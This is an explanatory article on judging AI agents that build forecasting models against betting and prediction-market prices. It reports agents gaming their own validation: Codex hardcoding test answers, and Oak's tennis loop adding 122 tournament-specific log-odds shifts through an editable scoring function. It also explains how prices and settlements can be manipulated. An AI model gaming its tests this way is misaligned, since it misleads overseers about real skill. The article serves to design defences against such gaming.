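# Market prices as an external yardstick for AI agents that build forecasting models

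## Background: forecasting agents, scores and betting prices

An automated research loop is a program in which an AI agent repeatedly edits a model, runs a test and keeps the changes that raise a score. Researchers now use these loops to build models that forecast things such as economic growth and hospital admissions. The loops run with little human supervision, and the agents sometimes raise their score without forecasting any better. One proposed safeguard is to judge the finished model against the probabilities implied by betting odds or prediction-market prices, which come from outside the loop.

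### The automated research loop

The best-known loop is *autoresearch*, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. It has three main files. The first holds the data and the test, and nobody changes it. The second holds the code of a small language model, all of which the agent may rewrite. The third holds instructions that a human writes in plain English. The agent edits the model code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks a single score for how well the model predicts text kept out of its training. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. The program runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

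Karpathy left his own agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Some critics replied that AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning models, had done much the same for years. But AutoML systems mostly try random or evolutionary variations, whereas the agent reads the results of earlier experiments and can write any code, including code that nobody thought to forbid.

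Karpathy also wrote that such a loop could improve "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Others soon tried it, including Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who used a variant to make the company's page-template software 53% faster in about 120 experiments (Willison, 2026).

### Why forecasting seems to suit the loop

Forecasting looks like an ideal candidate because past events are plentiful, their results are on record, and a computer can score thousands of forecasts in seconds. Sport is especially convenient. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build football betting models. They chose sport partly because it supplies many events of the same kind, whereas most forecasting benchmarks consist of one-off questions. The rules are also easy to fix in advance. *EvoCast* (2026), a loop designed for forecasting models, freezes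 the dataset, the target, the forecast horizon and the error measure before the agent's research begins.

Even under fixed rules, an agent's improvements may not hold up on new data, as an experiment at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia showed. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gave an agent the predictions of 23 professional forecasters for euro area growth and asked for a rule that combines them into one forecast. The benchmark was the simple average, which is known to be hard to beat. The agent could edit one script, and a locked program computed the error over 65 quarters ending in 2016. Three separate runs, totaling 661 experiments, cut the error of the simple average by 14%, 49% and 19%. Shin then scored each final script once on a holdout, meaning events kept from the agent and used only to check its finished model. The holdout covered the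 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 and was assembled after the searches had ended. Two of the scripts still beat the average, by 5% and 19%, but the third did 9% worse. Thirty-six quarters are too few to be confident even about the two that held up, and Shin treats the significance tests as descriptive only.

In Shin's third run, the agent fitted its rule too closely to the 65 quarters it could see, but nothing in Shin's account suggests that it cheated. Other agents have gamed their tests more crudely, as happened in a loop for forecasting tennis. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two commercial coding agents work on recognising verses of the Quran in error-strewn speech transcripts. The error of OpenAI's Codex was about a tenth of that of Anthropic's Claude Code, largely because Codex wrote the answers to individual test items into its program,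 between 19 and 41 verse numbers per run. It did not alter the scoring program, which was read-only. In a second study the researchers added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising stopped, and Codex lost its lead on the visible test. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the separate effect of each is unknown.

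An agent's score can improve without the agent getting better at forecasting, even when it does nothing odd. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported AI-written forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the official US ensemble, a combination of many expert teams' forecasts. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-analysed the reported 11% lead. The AI system had used hospital counts that officials had later corrected, while the expert teams had only the first, faulty counts. This is an example of leakage, in which a model receives information that would not have been available when the forecast was supposedly made. Where the latest count was barely corrected, the two sets of forecasts were level. Where it was corrected by more than a quarter, the AI system led by 31%. The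 method may well be good, since a revised version later topped the leaderboards when forecasting in real time.

### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast can't be marked simply right or wrong, so it is scored by how much probability it gave to what happened. The two most common scoring rules are the Brier score and log loss, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not.

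The Brier score and log loss are both proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and an exaggerated forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. The expected log loss is 0.61 for the honest forecast and 0.76 for the exaggerated one. The share of correctly picked winners, the measure most people would think of first, is not strictly proper because a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast count the same, so an agent that works to raise that share gains nothing from getting its probabilities right.

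The Brier score and log loss treat confident mistakes differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a 99% forecast for an event that does not happen. The forecast receives a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log loss of 4.6, which has no maximum. A few such errors can give a model a poor log loss even when its Brier score is respectable. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how many events are scored.

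In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents picked much the same winners at the football World Cup, but their ranking depended on the measure. Gemini had the best calibration on its top picks, meaning its stated probabilities were closest to how often those picks won, but it had the worst Brier score. Betting returns ranged from an 18.1% loss for Claude to a 10.3% gain for Grok, mostly because the agents staked different amounts at different odds.

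A forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compared a model of Italian football with the closing line, the last odds offered before an event starts. The model was well calibrated, but the market scored better because its forecasts separated likely from unlikely results more sharply.

### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. At odds of 1.91, a winning bet of £100 returns £191. The bettor breaks even if such bets win 52.4% of the time (1/1.91), which is called the implied probability.

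In a match between two equal players, a bookmaker might offer odds of 1.91 on each. The implied probabilities are 52.4% each, which add up to 104.7%. The extra 4.7 points are the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each probability by the total gives the fair probabilities, 50% each. Skipping this step would distort any comparison with a model, because the unadjusted price would look better than it is. Whoever wins the match, the raw 52.4% gets a log loss of 0.65, while the fair 50% gets 0.69.

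The margin is slightly larger than the bookmaker's profit rate. If customers stake £100 on each player, the bookmaker collects £200, pays out £191 and keeps £9, which is 4.5% of the money staked. Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, uses "margin" only for this smaller figure and treats confusing the two as a common error. When implied probabilities add up to 1.1, the bookmaker expects to keep 9.1% of stakes, not 10%. The difference is trivial at low margins, such as the margin of around 5.3% in *KellyBench*'s Premier League odds.

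With equal odds, every sensible way of removing the margin gives 50%. With unequal odds the methods disagree, because somebody has to decide how much of the margin sits on each side. There are three common methods:

- The proportional method divides every implied probability by their sum.
- The power method raises every implied probability to the same exponent, chosen so that the results add up to one.
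- Shin's method, named after the economist Hyun Song Shin, supposes that some bettors already know the result and that the bookmaker shades the odds as protection against them. It works out what share of such insiders would explain the margin, and then removes their effect.

For a favourite at 1.20 and an outsider at 4.50, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Method | Favourite | Outsider | Expected loss per £1 on favourite | Expected loss per £1 on outsider |
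|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (implied probability) | 83.3% | 22.2% | – | – |
| Proportional | 78.9% | 21.1% | 5p | 5p |
| Shin | 80.6% | 19.4% | 3p | 13p |
| Power | 81.5% | 18.5% | 2p | 17p |

The last two columns show what each method assumes. The proportional method assumes that all bets lose the same amount per unit staked, on average. But bets on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more per unit than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. The other two methods incorporate this bias.

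Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, compared the methods on 90,014 football matches and five bookmakers. The power and Shin methods had a lower log loss than the proportional method at every bookmaker. The gap between power and proportional was small, from about 0.0002 at Pinnacle to 0.0012 at Interwetten, on scores close to 1.004. Giving each of the three results a one-third chance would score 1.099. However, at several bookmakers, the methods that correct for the favourite-longshot bias predicted too few draws, while the proportional method got the number of draws about right. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) similarly found, in ten seasons of Spanish football, that the proportional method gave higher probabilities to draws and Shin's method gave higher probabilities to likely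 winners.

Anyone testing an agent should choose the removal method before seeing any results, because a model that beats the price by 0.001 in log loss under one method may not beat it under another.

### How different markets set a price

Bookmakers, betting exchanges, betting pools and prediction markets all produce numbers that convert into probabilities, but they arrive at them differently.

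A bookmaker is a firm that quotes odds and takes the other side of every bet. The odds start as the firm's own estimate plus a margin, and the firm can move them when bets or news arrive. *The profit-bias identity in sports betting* (2026) used hourly data on 1,103 games and found that changes in the bookmaker's price led to changes in the public's bets, and not the reverse. This suggests that the odds are not a running average of public opinion. The finding concerns the betting public as a whole, so a bookmaker may still pay close attention to a few customers it thinks are well informed. Some bookmakers restrict these customers instead.

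On a betting exchange, customers bet against one another. One person offers to back a team at certain odds, another accepts, and the latest odds are those at which two customers last agreed to bet. The operator earns a commission instead of building a margin into the odds. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) allows for a commission of 2% on net winnings at the exchange Betfair. Exchange prices would often be a cleaner yardstick, but Grady and colleagues used bookmakers' odds because better public data exist for them.

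Pooled betting, common in horse racing, has no quoted price until betting ends. All stakes go into one pool, the operator removes a cut known as the takeout, and the winners share the rest. If bettors put £600 of a £1,000 pool on one horse and the takeout is 15%, the remaining £850 pays £1.42 per pound staked on that horse. The horse's implied chance of winning, before the takeout, is its share of the pool, 60%.

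In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Most of these markets match buyers with sellers, as an exchange does. A price of 62 cents on a $1 contract implies a probability of 62%, give or take fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) uses sports contracts to test whether events happen as often as their prices imply. Prediction markets also cover elections, economic statistics and many other subjects on which bookmakers rarely take bets.

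### The argument for market prices as a yardstick

In the proposed check, an agent builds a model by any method. A tester then scores the model's probabilities and the market's fair probabilities on the same events with the same rule, and takes the difference. If the model averages a log loss of 0.600 and the price 0.605, the model's lead over the price is 0.005. (Closing line value, a measure popular among bettors, compares the odds taken on a bet with the closing odds on the same bet, and needs no results.) A lead is supposed to show that the model forecasts well, which the agent's own test score could not. That conclusion depends on five premises.

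1. **The agent cannot alter the price.** If it could change the stored odds, or the code that reads them, it could produce a lead without improving its forecasts.
2. **The price is accurate.** Beating a careless price proves little, just as beating a weak chess player does.
3. **A lead over the price shows forecasting skill.** The model must owe its lead to better use of the information available at the time, and not to later information or to a quirk in how the tester removed the margin.
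4. **The lead can be measured on a feasible number of events.** Luck produces leads too, and a small real lead may take a very large number of matches to tell apart from a lucky one.
5. **Prices exist for the questions that matter.** A yardstick that covers only football and tennis says nothing direct about a model of inflation, elections or epidemics.

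## What it takes for a yardstick to be out of the agent's reach

The first premise, that the agent cannot alter the price, covers more than the price itself. An agent could create a false lead by changing any of four things:

- the scoring code, which reads the forecasts, the prices and the results and computes the lead
- the stored data, meaning the files that hold past prices and results
- the live price, which moves when people bet or trade
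- the result of the event, or the official record from which the market settles its bets

Suppose the closing line gave a player a 70% chance and the player won. An agent that could edit the stored data might change the 70% to 40%, and almost any sensible forecast would then beat the "market". An agent with a betting account might get the same effect by pushing the live price down just before the tester records it.

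The tester can use file permissions to stop the agent from changing the code and the data. The price and the result of a past event are also out of reach, since nobody can bet on last year's Wimbledon final or change who won it. A stored closing line for a finished match is therefore about as fixed as a yardstick can be. If the event has not happened yet, both the price and the result are open to interference, at least in principle.

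### The tennis loop

An agent can also beat a good yardstick without touching any of the four. *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation on 245K tennis matches* (Nick Oak, 2026) describes a loop that came close to doing so. The account is from Oak, the loop's developer, who also published the code, including the gamed version.

In March 2026 Oak built a model that predicts the winners of professional tennis matches and set an automated research loop to improve it. The model learned from 132,503 men's and 112,343 women's matches, and the loop tested it on 607 men's and 335 women's matches from 2026. The model's main input was the Elo rating, a score from chess that rises when a player wins, and rises more when the opponent is strong.

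The score was ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks matches. If each forecast is the probability that the player listed first wins, ROC-AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen match that the first player won than to a randomly chosen match that the first player lost. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order counts, so halving every probability would not change the score. Oak averaged the men's and women's figures, and the starting model scored 0.7454.

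In each round a fresh agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, read the instructions and a log of earlier attempts. It could edit four files, which held the settings, the ratings, the input features and the model. The instructions put the data, the tests and the script that accepted or rejected changes off limits. But the function that computed the score was in the model file, so the agents could edit it.

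Progress in the first eleven rounds looked real. The largest single gain, 0.0055, came from giving the men's and women's models separate settings. Others came from separate ratings for clay, grass and hard courts, and from features such as a player's form during the season. The score reached 0.7609, which Oak regards as the honest peak.

After a few rounds without improvement, the agents began to add specialists, small models for narrow groups of matches, such as clay-court matches in the round of 16. In round 22 they added specialists for single tournaments. The one for Delray Beach completely overrode the general model, although by Oak's estimate the test set held perhaps five matches from that tournament. The number of specialists rose from 7 to 18 in that round, and the score rose by 0.0091. A handful of matches is far too few to learn from, but each step was easy to defend because tournaments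 differ in their courts and climate.

The agents then added fixed corrections to the forecasts for particular tournaments and rounds. One correction added 3.75 to the log-odds for quarter-finals in Dubai, which turns a 50% forecast into 98%. Another, for an early round in Adelaide, affected perhaps two matches. By round 33 of the agents' work, there were 122 of these corrections and the score was 0.8523. One round of work had added 0.0212 to the score, more than all the honest rounds combined.

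Oak describes this as the loop rewriting the referee. But the shifts were in the model's prediction function, and the ROC-AUC calculation could have been entirely correct. The agents had done something closer to writing the answers into the model, much as Codex did with verse numbers in the Quran study by Askarbekuly and colleagues. They may have read the results or tried values until the score rose, but the effect is the same either way.

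Oak moved the scoring function to its own file, made the acceptance script reject any run that changes this file, and added a check on the spread of the forecasts. Every forecast must be between 1% and 99%, the average must be between 35% and 65%, and the standard deviation must exceed 5 points. After these repairs the score was 0.7449, slightly below the loop's starting score.

The few lines that protect the scoring file keep agents from changing the scoring code, but agents may still edit the prediction function. A shift of 2 on the log-odds scale turns 50% into 88%, which is well inside the permitted range. Oak says the lines "solved the whole class of problem", but concedes that a clever agent could get round the checks on the forecasts, and also recommends a separate holdout and an automatic pause when the score suddenly jumps.

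About 200 further rounds of cleaner loops levelled off at 0.7611. This score isn't comparable with the starting 0.7454, though Oak's article presents it as a genuine improvement. Posting on the forum Hacker News as buildoak, Oak explained that 0.7611 was for men's matches only, and that the women's matches had been dropped because their data were noisier. The resulting model picked 68.5% of winners, while the original men's model had picked 68.7%, so there is little evidence that the 200 rounds improved the forecasts. Even the legitimate score of 0.7609 is probably a little too high, because the agents had kept whichever changes did best on the same 942 matches.

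### What a closing line would have added

While describing the original model, Oak asked any readers from sports betting whether 68.7% was a good performance. Comparing the model with the closing line would have settled the question, because it would have measured how far the model trailed or led the market on the same matches. ROC-AUC alone can't settle it, because it depends on how predictable the matches were.

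A closing line would also have made the late scores look suspicious. If the closing odds had scored 0.78, for example, a score of 0.8523 from a model built on free data would have been far too good to believe. But the cheating could not have been identified from the line alone, since the shifted model would simply have appeared to beat the market easily.

Three invented matches show why. The agent starts with an honest model that is slightly worse than the market. It then adds 2 to the log-odds in matches A and C, which the first player won, and subtracts 2 in match B, which the first player lost.

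| Match | Fair closing probability | Honest model | Model with shifts | First player won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 90% | Yes |
| B | 70% | 72% | 26% | No |
| C | 55% | 52% | 89% | Yes |
| Average log loss | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.17 | |

The model without shifts scores 0.07 worse than the price. The model with shifts scores 0.60 better, a very large margin, although nobody has changed the price, the results, the stored data or the scoring code. The shifts contain no knowledge of tennis, so they will make forecasts of new matches worse. Suppose a match next year looks the same as match A beforehand, but the first player loses. The 90% forecast then has a log loss of 2.31, against 0.92 for the price.

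So even when the agent cannot alter the price, the tester still has to compare the finished model with that price on a sealed holdout. Shin, whose agent combined growth forecasts, also kept a log of everything the agent tried, so readers can see how long the search was as well as how it ended. If Oak had set aside a few hundred matches that the loop never scored, the 122 shifts would probably have shown up as a loss.

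### How far a trade moves a live price

The safest way to keep the agent from seeing the results is to ask about events that have not happened yet. But the market is then still open, and an agent with money could move the price that the tester will judge it against.

An agent that can move the market price can appear to beat it without improving its own forecast. If an event has a true probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Suppose *q*, the agent's forecast and the market price are all 60%. The forecast and the price then have the same expected score, 0.24. If the agent pushes the price down to 50% just before the tester records it, the price's expected score worsens to 0.25, and the agent appears to lead by 0.01 though its forecast hasn't changed. An agent judged by closing line value would instead buy early, then buy again at the end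 to raise the closing price above what it first paid.

Until recently, most researchers thought that such pushes do not last. In a 1998 study, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises the other evidence. In laboratory markets, traders expected manipulation and discounted the manipulators' orders. Historical attempts to push election markets had only brief effects. In one theoretical model, a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because the chance to profit from mispriced contracts attracts more well-informed traders.

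The results of a large field experiment are less reassuring. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report an experiment they ran in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade in a currency that could at the time be converted into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups, and placed bets to push the price up by 5 points in the first, down by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They then tracked the resulting 10-point gap between the first two groups over time.

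| Time after the bets | Gap remaining | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders learn from the price. A trader who sees 55% instead of 50% may reasonably suppose that someone else knows something, and adjust their own estimate instead of betting against the move. A very large push might look less plausible and lead more traders to bet against it. Camerer's bettors, by contrast, probably agreed roughly on what each horse's odds should be, so they had less reason to learn from the tote board.

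These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move. In markets with an above-median number of traders, other people undid 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. Where traders could also consult an estimate for the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, they undid 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference could be chance.

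The currency doesn't seem to explain the result. In a follow-up, the researchers pushed prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars. The average bet cost $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but a gap remained on every day they recorded.

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a trader's push on the price could last longer in a market with millions of dollars at stake, though they have not tested this. Other traders would need much more money to reverse the push, and an expensive trade might persuade more people that the buyer knew something.

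*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market in which one rich bettor has a mistaken opinion. The price moved in proportion to that bettor's share of all the money in the market, then recovered as the others learned about the election. It recovered more slowly when the others copied the market price or were slow to change their minds. The rich bettor is known to be wrong because the simulation fixes the true probability in advance, but in a real market it is hard to tell whether a large bettor is mistaken. In 2024 a French bettor put about $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, a prediction market, and pushed up Trump's price. Trump won, so what some people took for manipulation may have been a well-informed trade.

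### Liquid markets and thin ones

If pushes to a price can last, the main protection is their cost. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much money typically accompanies a 5-point price change. The median was $21,773. In sports markets it was $110,183, about sixteen times the $6,800 in markets on culture. The figure also rose with past trading volume, from $5,171 in the fifth of markets with the least volume to $56,927 in the fifth with the most.

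These figures are rough guides, because they measure the money that accompanied price changes and not what it would cost to move a price deliberately. The medians cover only the 43% of examined contracts in which trading had a detectable effect on price. Moving a price also costs less than the sum traded, because the buyer gets contracts in return and can sell them later, perhaps at a modest loss.

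How easily an agent can move a price matters when choosing a yardstick. An agent with a few hundred dollars could do little to the market price on a major football match. It might move the price on an obscure question about a film award by several points, and the price could stay there for days. A bet changes a bookmaker's odds only if the firm decides to react.

As Ibrahim and Zaki point out, a market can be right on average and still spend hours or days at a price that a few one-sided trades produced. A tester who records a single price at a known moment risks recording such a price. Ibrahim and Zaki found 44,976 episodes in which concentrated buying or selling accompanied a move of at least 5 points, though many were doubtless reactions to news.

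Averaging the price over several hours makes a brief attempt to move it less effective, because the agent has to hold the price away from its natural level for longer. But an average includes older information, so it is slightly easier to beat than the last price. A tester can also keep the recording time secret, or record the price before the agent sees the question.

### Trading volume as a poor guide

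Trading volume, which many testers would use to pick liquid markets, is unreliable because wash trading can inflate it. A wash trade is a sale between accounts that belong to the same person or to people working together, so it adds volume without really changing anyone's position.

In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated that nearly 25% of all trading on Polymarket up to October 2025 fitted the pattern of wash trading. Their method first scores each account by how often it closes its positions before the event is decided, then repeatedly moves that score towards the scores of the accounts it trades with. Wash traders' scores stay high because they trade mostly with each other, while the scores of honest traders who close positions often, such as professional market makers, fall because they trade with all sorts of accounts.

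The share reached almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. The method flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that many users were hoping for free tokens, which crypto companies often give to their most active customers. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and did not check identities, so the activity cost little.

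Other estimates are lower. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same method to a narrower set of Polymarket markets and flagged 13.8% of traded shares. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median of 0.97% across 600 markets, with a maximum of 22.2%. Its test misses schemes that involve several accounts, so that figure is a lower bound. None of these studies can prove that a given trade was fictitious.

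Inflated volume matters for the yardstick mainly because it makes a thin market look deep. Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". Ibrahim and Zaki measured how far a trade moves the price, which is a better guide to depth than volume. The two measures can differ a lot. Sports had both the highest share of suspected wash trading and the highest cost of moving a price.

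Wash trades can also distort the price itself. A tester who uses the price of the last trade may be using one set between two accounts with the same owner. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell avoids this, but in a thin market one small offer can move the midpoint without any trade.

### Interfering with the result

A bettor who can't profit by moving the price may try to change what the market pays out on. Polymarket had two striking cases of this in 2026, and neither involved hacking the market.

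On 12 February, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai and colleagues found that large orders then began to arrive on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of each window. Net order flow in those seconds rose by about 50%. When the outcome was close, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders did not reflect real news about Bitcoin.

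The researchers classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. In the manipulated windows, 821 accounts made $8.2 million, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits and can't observe anyone's intentions. Innocent hedging by traders who had sold the contracts, which the researchers also considered, is a poor explanation for the late orders. The pushes overturned results when one side was nearly certain to win, and a trader has almost nothing left to hedge at that point.

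Polymarket largely ended the problem by changing how it settled the contract. In August 2026 it replaced the price at a single instant with an average, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The suspect windows earned 921 accounts that the researchers identified as manipulators $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. A longer contract also helped. Late order flow rose by only about 7% at the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute contract.

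In the second case, Polymarket settled bets on the temperature in Paris from one sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, reported that on 6 April the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed no such rise. One user had bet heavily on more than 21°C when most people expected 18°C, and made almost €30,000. DL News reported a second spike on 15 April. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint after finding physical signs of tampering at an instrument. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport but let the bets stand.

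A corrupted result usually affects the market's score about as much as that of a forecaster who had no part in the interference. If the forecast and the market price were both 95% and the event didn't happen, both get a log loss of 3.00 and the forecaster's lead doesn't change. But a forecaster who knew about the interference could forecast 5%, get a log loss of 0.05, and beat the price by 2.94 on a single event. A tester can reduce this risk by choosing events whose results many people observe independently. A grand slam final is much safer than a reading from one thermometer, although smaller sporting events can be fixed.

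### Agents that forecast and agents that trade

Most of these dangers shrink if the agent submits forecasts and never trades. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes such a benchmark, in which agents submit sealed probabilities for questions taken from Polymarket. The benchmark compares their Brier scores with that of the midpoint price at the deadline, so an agent that just copies the price gets a lead of zero. The scoring code runs on a public blockchain where nobody can quietly change it, and the outcomes of the questions come from the settlement system that Polymarket uses.

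This closes off the code and the stored data very well. The other two are harder to close off. Anyone may enter the benchmark, so the owner of an agent could trade on the same question from a separate account. The system also passes on whatever answer Polymarket's settlement produces, even though its designers write that "No curator can manipulate resolution". In a case like the Paris one, it would have recorded the wrong temperature.

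Agents that trade with real money need more care, because their own orders affect the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six leading AI models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, but the average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. This gap suggests that profit depends on much besides forecasting. A better test would compare the probability the agent states before each trade with the price at that moment. The trade itself then couldn't affect the comparison, although the agent's earlier orders may still have influenced the price in a thin market.

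A company that wants its model to top a public ranking has a motive to push prices, even if the model itself has no trading account. The tester therefore needs a rule that nobody with a stake in the score trades in the markets used for the test. Breaking that rule in large sports markets would be expensive and probably wouldn't achieve much. In thin markets, the tester has to rely on people following it.

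### When automated traders set the price

The proposal treats the market as separate from AI agents, but this is becoming less true. *The Price Machine*, a commentary on Polymarket, reports that fourteen of the twenty most profitable accounts there are bots and that over 30% of account activity is automated. Bots also did a large share of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment.

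*The Price Machine* argues that trading bots change what the price measures. Many successful bots don't forecast the event. They look for gaps between related prices, such as the Bitcoin price on Binance and the price of the matching Polymarket contract, and trade before anyone else reacts. The commentary compares the result to a thermometer that reads other thermometers. It accepts that the market has become faster and more accurate, but argues that the price no longer reveals what people believe.

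That loss hardly matters for a yardstick. The tester wants to know whether the model forecasts better than a strong benchmark, so the tester scores both the model and the market price against what happened. If bots remove mistakes from the price, it becomes harder to beat, and beating it means more. Bots that trade between venues may also make manipulation harder, because they profit from correcting a distorted price. This fits Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that prices recovered faster where traders could consult another estimate.

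A market price can share the agent's errors if many traders use the same AI model as the agent under test. Suppose this model rates a certain kind of event at 60% when the true chance is 50%. The price drifts to 60%, the agent also forecasts 60%, and its lead over the price is zero. The tester might conclude that the agent is as good as a well-informed market, when both have made the same mistake. The comparison with the price would not reveal the mistake, but the results eventually would, since events priced at 60% would happen only half the time. An agent that avoided the error and forecast 50% would still beat the price by 0.01 in expected Brier score.

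Automated trading also makes prices on different sites less independent. If bots keep prices on Polymarket and Kalshi close together, beating both is not much stronger evidence of skill than beating one, and trades that push the price on one site may briefly move it on the other.

The yardstick also changes if market prices become more accurate. A model that led the price by 0.005 in 2024 and trails it by 0.002 in 2026 may not have become worse, because the traders may have become better. To find out which of two models is better, a tester should run both on the same events instead of comparing their leads from different years.

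## How accurate betting closing lines are

The second premise is that the price is accurate. Researchers often defend betting prices by calling the market efficient, but people use that word for three different claims:

- Prices are calibrated, so events priced at 60% happen about 60% of the time.
- No known method of betting makes a profit after the bookmaker's margin.
- No forecast is more accurate than the price.

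Market prices can be well calibrated and still be less accurate than another forecast, or leave room for profitable bets. Suppose home teams have an 80% chance of winning in half of a league's matches and a 40% chance in the other half, and a bookmaker prices them all at 60%. The prices are perfectly calibrated, because home teams win 60% of the time overall. But anyone who can distinguish the two kinds of match has a better forecast, with an expected Brier score of 0.20 against the bookmaker's 0.24. At odds of 1.59, which include a margin of about 5%, that person could back the stronger home teams and make an average profit of 27% of the amount staked.

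Now suppose a bookmaker prices a group of teams at 60% and they win 62% of the time. The prices are miscalibrated, but backing these teams at 1.59 still loses 1.4%. Because of the bookmaker's margin, the bet becomes profitable only when the true chance exceeds about 63%. At that point, a forecaster who knew the true chance would have a log loss about 0.002 lower than the price's but still couldn't make money.

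Closing prices can serve as a yardstick only if it is at least roughly true that no forecast is more accurate. That claim implies that the prices are calibrated, since otherwise anyone could improve on them by correcting the miscalibration. Nobody can prove the claim, because it covers forecasts that nobody has made yet. Researchers can only compare prices with results and with particular rival forecasts.

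### Football

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, compared the average closing odds of up to 32 bookmakers with the results of 479,440 matches in 818 leagues. They sorted the outcomes into narrow groups by implied probability. Across the groups, how often the outcomes happened rose almost exactly in a straight line, by ten or eleven points for each ten-point increase in implied probability. This is strong evidence of calibration, but the lazy bookmaker would pass the same test.

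Home teams won about 3.4 percentage points less often than the raw odds implied, whatever the odds were. Much of that gap is the bookmaker's margin, but it reduces the return on outsiders far more than on favourites. On the fitted line, a home team at odds of 1.25 (an implied 80% chance) wins 77% of the time, so backing it loses 4% of the stake on average. A home team at 5.00 (20%) wins 17% of the time, and backing it loses 17%, which is consistent with the favourite-longshot bias.

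Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, measured the bias in 84,230 matches from 22 European leagues, again using average closing odds. They removed the margin by the proportional method and sorted the bets into ten groups by probability. Bets in the least likely group, with an average probability of 14%, lost 17% of the money staked, while those in the most likely group, with an average of 63%, lost 2%. These losses imply that the 14% outcomes happened about 12% of the time and the 63% outcomes about 66%.

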